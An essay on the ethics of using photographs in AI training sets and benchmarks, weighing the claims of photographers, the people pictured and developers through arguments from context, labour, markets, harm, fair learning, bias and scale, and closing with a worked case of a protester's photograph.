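In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can break the norms, even if the information was never secret.

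One argument about datasets is that consent covers only the uses a person could foresee when giving it. Goetze (2024) argues similarly in *AI Art is Theft* that artists who post their work online accept that other artists will learn from it, because that is a long-standing custom. No such custom covers mass copying to build an image generator, so Goetze thinks developers needed explicit consent.

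In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study based on interviews with queer artists, the interviewees judged whether a use was acceptable partly by how they had expected others to use their work. The study is about refusing and resisting generative AI, so it is poor evidence of what most artists think.

Foreseeability can't be the only test, though. Historians often use old letters and photographs in ways that nobody foresaw, and few people think a historian needs permission from everyone in a 1930s street scene. It seems to matter more whether the new use changes what can happen to the person. A history book rarely does, but a face recognition system can let a stranger identify someone in a crowd.

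Expectations also change. Prabhu and Birhane complain that ImageNet helped to create a culture in which researchers treat pictures of real people as free raw material. Many people who post a picture in 2026 know that AI companies collect pictures, so a developer could argue that the norm now permits it. But Nissenbaum does not accept a practice just because people have got used to it. In her view, a practice that breaks an established norm has to serve the purposes and values of the setting better than the old practice did, and face recognition does not serve the purposes of a family album. The developer's argument has some force for adults who post selfies today, but very little for people whose pictures somebody else posted.

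### Work without pay

Goetze's main argument draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people own themselves and therefore own their labour. If they mix that labour with materials they are entitled to use, they own the result. Artists work with ideas, stories and techniques that belong to nobody, so they own their pictures. On this view, a developer who takes those pictures to build a model is like a baker who makes a cake with grain stolen from a farmer. The baker did real work but was not entitled to use the grain.

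Goetze does not claim that this ethical argument holds under American law. In 1991, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that hard work alone earns copyright.

The labour argument fits photographs less well than paintings, because part of a portrait is the subject's face, which the photographer did not make. Locke's claim that people own themselves applies to the subject as well. A stranger photographed on the street might dispute that the photographer was entitled to use their face as material. Goetze does not discuss this, but anyone who accepts the labour argument for photographers should probably grant the people photographed some claim too.

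The objection Goetze takes most seriously is that artists also learn from each other's work without asking. If that is not theft, it is hard to see why training a model would be. Goetze replies that artists accept borrowing among themselves but have never accepted mass copying by developers. Generators also make artists poorer and large technology companies richer, at a speed no human imitator could match.

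The reply about income applies even when nobody's labour is taken. Suppose a company trained a generator only on photographs whose copyright had expired, and the generator still put stock photographers out of work. They would lose just as much, although nobody had used their pictures. Goetze accepts that royalties would not remove this inequality. The copying itself is therefore wrong mainly because it breaks the custom, so the labour argument depends heavily on the argument about context.

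Two philosophers have recently looked for a right that would let creators refuse AI training on their work without restricting people who learn from it. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) discusses James McIntyre's proposal that a website can admit readers and ban crawlers, just as an art gallery can admit visitors and ban cameras. Bozenhard objects that this gives the right to the website's owner. Few artists can bargain with a powerful gallery or platform, and Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, which users in many countries have no practical way to opt out of. The person in a photograph is in an even weaker position and may not have an account on the site.

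Bozenhard suggests relying on responsibility instead. We can praise a novelist for a clever use of Homer or blame a plagiarist, and either can give reasons for what they did. A model cannot give reasons, so Bozenhard thinks it is fair to restrict training without restricting human artists. But the developers who chose the training data can give reasons too. Bozenhard worries that holding them responsible would spread responsibility too widely. That may be true of a scrape of the whole web, but the team behind a benchmark of 5,000 photographs can take responsibility for every picture.

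Other critics doubt that artists' losses justify stronger rights. Craig (2025), in *The AI-Copyright Trap*, rejects the assumption that anything valuable must have an owner, and argues that expanding copyright would mostly benefit a small group of powerful rights holders. Silk (2025) also warns against overexpanding copyright out of sympathy for artists. Getty's contracts partly support Craig's warning, since a training fee would go to the agency first. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a new right over AI training, but they would give it to copyright holders, so a photographer who had sold the copyright could get nothing from it.

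Even if these arguments are right, a developer may still owe photographers something. It can pay them directly for using their pictures, even if the law gives them no new property right.

### Taking away customers

The narrower market argument is that a developer should get a licence before using someone's work to sell a substitute for it. The U.S. Copyright Office and Judge Chhabria would extend this to market dilution. Geddes (2026), in *The New Art Forgers*, points out that since the mid-nineteenth century infringement has depended on substantial similarity between two works.

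Competition is not wrong in itself. A young photographer who studies Getty's catalogue and then undercuts Getty has done nothing unfair. The reply is that the photographer doesn't need to copy millions of files, and a company that does could often pay for them. That is a good reason to pay when the product competes with the pictures, but not when it does something else, such as counting bicycles.

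### Harm to the person pictured

Dataset builders should not expose people to serious risk without a good reason, and the risk to someone in a photograph is the same whoever owns the copyright. Prabhu and Birhane give the example of a sex worker in a country where sex work is a crime. If face search software matches her picture in a dataset to her real name, she is in the same danger whether or not the photographer signed a licence, and even if the dataset builder took the photograph.

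A sceptic can fairly argue that most people in most datasets come to no harm, and that one more copy of a public picture adds almost no risk on average. But the risk is very uneven, and a dataset builder usually cannot tell who in the pictures has a reason to hide. Blurring faces reduces accuracy in object recognition very little, so even a small chance of serious harm justifies it.

The harm argument supports taking precautions more than it supports asking for consent. If a dataset builder blurs a man's face and crops out his street sign, the risk to him may be close to zero, but he might still mind being in the dataset. He would then have to object to the photograph being used outside its original context, rather than to the risk of harm.

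Consent from the people pictured also does not address harm to anyone else. A volunteer whose face helps train a surveillance system may never be harmed by it, while a stranger the system misidentifies could be arrested. The builder has to consider people like this stranger separately.

### Learning from a photograph

In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2021) make the best-known case for letting developers copy. Copyright protects a photographer's expression, such as composition and lighting, but not the facts in the picture. A company building a self-driving car copies photographs of stop signs so that the car can recognise the signs, not for the photographs' composition. Unlike a person, a computer has to copy the picture to learn what a stop sign looks like. Lemley and Casey conclude that copying a work to use its unprotected parts should normally be lawful.

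Industry makes a broader version of the argument. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, published by the investment firm a16z, argues that anyone who can lawfully access information should be free to analyse it and build on it. Craig also thinks training needs no permission from the copyright owner, because it turns a work into statistics without communicating anything to anybody, and a model is not an audience.

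University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* argues that if extracting ideas excuses a company that copies books, it should excuse a student even more, since people remember less of what they read and produce far less competing work. Lemley and Casey would partly agree, because they want the same freedom for people, such as scientists who photocopy articles to get at the data. This objection is stronger against companies that want the freedom only for themselves.

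Lemley and Casey think fair use is much harder to defend when a system learns the expression itself, such as how to write a song in a particular singer's style. A generator trained to imitate one photographer's portraits would raise the same problem.

Face recognition shows that the learning argument settles little about ethics. Lemley and Casey observe that such software needs to know what people look like in different lighting, with and without a hat or a beard. Because these are facts, the photographer does not own them, but the person in the photograph may still want to keep them from the developer. The argument can be used against a photographer who claims control over the face, but it is not a reason for the subject to accept the use.

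Lemley and Casey share some of the worries about surveillance but, like Creative Commons, think copyright is the wrong tool for addressing them. Sobel made the same point in a comment to the US Patent and Trademark Office, adding that face recognition might still need regulation.

### Better data for people whom systems fail

The bias argument concerns people outside the dispute between developers and copyright owners. Systems tend to work worse for groups that are rare in their training data. If developers can safely use only free or licensed pictures, some groups will be rarer still. The law professor Amanda Levendowski therefore argued in 2018 that fair use can "promote creation of fairer AI systems", in a passage that Lemley and Casey quote.

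Mistakes by pedestrian detectors put people at risk, and Prabhu and Birhane cite research in which detectors made more mistakes with people who have dark skin. Someone crossing a road has a stronger interest in being detected by a car than a photographer has in controlling the use of one street photograph among millions.

Lemley and Casey give MegaFace and IBM's Diversity in Faces as examples. They defend both projects as attempts to make face recognition fairer, and regret that journalists criticised the projects instead of praising them. But both used Creative Commons photographs, so they are poor evidence that developers need unlicensed pictures.

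Copying more pictures from the web does not automatically correct a bias. In *Flickr Africa*'s sample from Sierra Leone, foreigners had taken far more of the pictures than locals. If a builder collects more faces from a small minority without asking, its members bear more of the risk, including the risk that the police will use the improved system on them. A builder who wants to help a group could start by asking some of its members.

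The argument is strongest for large training sets used to build systems that do not identify anyone and whose mistakes are dangerous, such as pedestrian detectors. It is weakest for benchmarks, because their makers can recruit and pay the people they need.

### Asking everyone

Nobody can have a duty to ask the owners of a billion photographs for permission, because finding and asking them all is impossible. Lemley and Casey note that most photographs carry no information about who owns them. They argue that requiring permission would prevent the use, except by companies such as Google and Facebook that already hold large collections, and would not get photographers paid.

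Copyhype, a copyright blog, replies that AI companies pay their engineers, chip makers and power suppliers, and that only authors and other copyright owners have to justify being paid. That is a fair answer to a company that complains about the cost, but it does not solve the problem of finding the owners. A company can buy electricity with one contract but may need a million contracts for a million photographs.

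Agencies and collecting societies can reduce the number of contracts needed to license photographs. In 2021, Lemley and Casey expected that equivalents of the American music licensing societies for training data were a long way off. Shutterstock began licensing pictures to OpenAI that year, so they were probably too pessimistic about stock photographs. However, an agency cannot consent to face scans on behalf of strangers who appear in the pictures.

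FHIBE, with about 2,000 people, shows that dataset builders can ask permission for a benchmark, but not that they could for billions of pictures. Builders still choose how large to make a dataset and whether it needs recognisable people. If it is too large for them to ask everyone, they are excused from asking, but they should still blur faces, leave out family blogs and delete a picture when someone objects.

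### Leaving it to lawmakers

A developer might accept all of this and still say that legislatures should weigh these interests. Elected lawmakers can hear from everyone, and their rules apply equally to all companies. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, compares copyright to a hydraulic system, in which pressure in one place affects others. For example, if lawmakers restrict what developers can train on, they may have to be more lenient about what models produce. On this view, someone who adds private duties may upset a balance that lawmakers worked out with more information.

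The arguments raised depend on who takes part in the debate. Craig describes a 2019 review of copyright law by a Canadian parliamentary committee, in which very few witnesses opposed an exception for automated analysis and only one argued for collective licensing. The committee recommended the exception, but the government did not act on it and instead held a consultation in 2021. There, technology companies, scholars and user groups generally supported an exception, while the creative industries opposed it.

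Craig's account does not mention anyone who spoke for people in photographs. Those people had little reason to attend a hearing about copyright, and a compromise between developers and publishers cannot settle their claims. European lawmakers considered them separately in data protection law, so a developer in Germany who follows both copyright and data protection law has a better case that obeying the law is enough than one in an American state without a biometric privacy law. Congress has also left the courts to strike much of the copyright balance through fair use.

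Even a well-made law usually sets only a minimum standard of conduct. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, argues that copyright law alone cannot capture the effects of generative AI, and criticises people who equate unethical behaviour with illegal behaviour. A developer can also make the reverse mistake by inferring from a favourable court judgment that nobody has a fair complaint.

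A refusal can also matter even if it is not enforceable. *Don't train your model on my novel* found that a sizeable minority of recent novels carry a statement forbidding AI training. These statements probably have no legal force, but a researcher who reads one knows what the author wants. The same is true of a photographer's "no AI training" note under a picture.

The developer's best argument is that a company that pays photographers and honours every refusal may lose business to one that does neither. That is a good reason to put the most important duties into law. It is a weaker excuse for a university group that builds a benchmark, because the group has no customers to lose.

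### Whom the arguments help

| Argument | Mainly helps | Has little force when |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Subjects, and photographers who shared a picture with a particular audience | The person knew about the use and chose to share the picture |
| Labour | Photographers | The photographer is willing and paid |
| Market | Publishers, and photographers who sell their work | The product does not compete with the pictures |
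| Harm | Subjects | Nobody could recognise them |
| Learning | Developers | A builder publishes the pictures, or the subject objects |
| Bias | People whom systems would otherwise fail | The dataset is small enough to recruit for |
| Scale | Builders of very large datasets | Someone has already refused |
| Legislative balance | Those whom lawmakers listened to | The affected people had no say |

The first four arguments all support duties beyond the law, but those duties can conflict. A photographer may want a credit beside the picture, while the woman in it wants no name attached, because the photographer's name can lead a stranger to hers. The builder can often credit the photographer and protect the woman by thanking all the photographers in one alphabetical list that does not say who took which picture. The photographer gets less publicity this way, but that is usually a smaller harm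 than being identified.

Money can cause a similar conflict. If a builder pays photographers for each picture, a photographer loses a fee whenever a subject withdraws. The builder should pay the fee anyway, so that the photographer has no financial reason to discourage the subject from withdrawing.

### A protester's picture in a training set

Suppose a freelance photographer photographs a woman shouting at a march, and her face is visible. A newspaper prints the picture. The photographer's agency then licenses it for a training set of 50 million pictures, which a company will use to train software that describes photographs to blind people. The photographer is happy with the fee and the project. The protester hears about it and writes to the company to say she does not consent.

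The company has a valid licence, so copyright law gives her no way to stop it. The labour and market arguments don't help her either, because the photographer and the agency have agreed and been paid. If the photographer had objected, the learning argument would have helped the company, since the software needs to learn what a march looks like, not how this photographer framed one.

Her own case rests on context and harm. She marched to be seen, and she could expect to appear in a newspaper or a history book. Press photographers do not normally need consent at a public protest, and they could hardly report on one if they needed it. But expecting news coverage does not mean expecting to appear in training data for software. The harm is probably small if the software only learns to describe crowds and the company keeps the file private. It would be much greater if the caption named her, because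 the file would then record her political views, which European data protection law treats as sensitive.

The bias argument gives the company a reason to want pictures of protests, including protests by minorities. If most protesters refused, the software might describe marches badly, and blind users would be worse off. But leaving out one picture among 50 million would make no noticeable difference. The company could not have asked everyone in the training set, but it no longer needs to ask her. A law that allows the company to use the picture does not require it to do so.

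The company should therefore remove the picture before training. If it has already trained the model, it can reasonably delete the file and leave it out of the next version, provided that the model cannot reproduce the picture or identify her. Retraining a large model over one harmless picture would be disproportionate.

Her refusal should not bind the newspaper, which has a public reason to show what happened. The same distinction would apply if the person refusing were a police officer photographed hitting a marcher. The company could remove the officer's picture without hiding what the officer did, because the newspaper would still have it.

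If the company were training face recognition software, it should have asked her first, and her refusal should be decisive. The software would learn from faces, the part of the picture she has most reason to protect, and the police could use it to identify people at the next march.

### The same picture in a benchmark

Suppose a university group licenses the picture for a benchmark of 5,000 photographs that tests whether software describes protesters fairly. The group plans to publish the files so that other laboratories can use them.

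The protester's case is much stronger if the group publishes her photograph in a benchmark. Thousands of strangers may download it, and researchers may print it in papers beside the software's label for her, perhaps "an angry woman" or "a rioter". Hardly anyone would look at her picture in a training set. The learning argument also gives the group less support, because publishing the files shows everyone the whole photograph, including the photographer's creative expression. The agency's licence can authorise publication without resolving the protester's objection.

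With 5,000 pictures, the group cannot argue that it has too many to try to find the people in them. It can contact the organisers of a march or ask the photographer for help. It should do this before publication, because removing a picture later changes the benchmark.

The group's best reply is that requiring consent could bias the benchmark. Testing whether software describes protesters unfairly requires pictures of real protests, and people who agree to be included may differ from those who refuse. Those with most to fear from the police are probably more likely to refuse, and they may be the people the software describes worst. The group could ask permission to use pictures with blurred faces, stage some scenes with paid volunteers, or keep the most sensitive pictures on a private server. Each option would make the test a little less realistic or less convenient.

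None of this means that researchers need her picture in particular. The photographer probably took dozens of others that day, and someone in one of them may gladly agree to its use. Researchers might need this photograph if they were studying it specifically, for example because it had become famous and a popular chatbot repeatedly mislabelled her as a rioter. They could then describe the error in a paper and print the picture with her face hidden, without putting the file in a benchmark.
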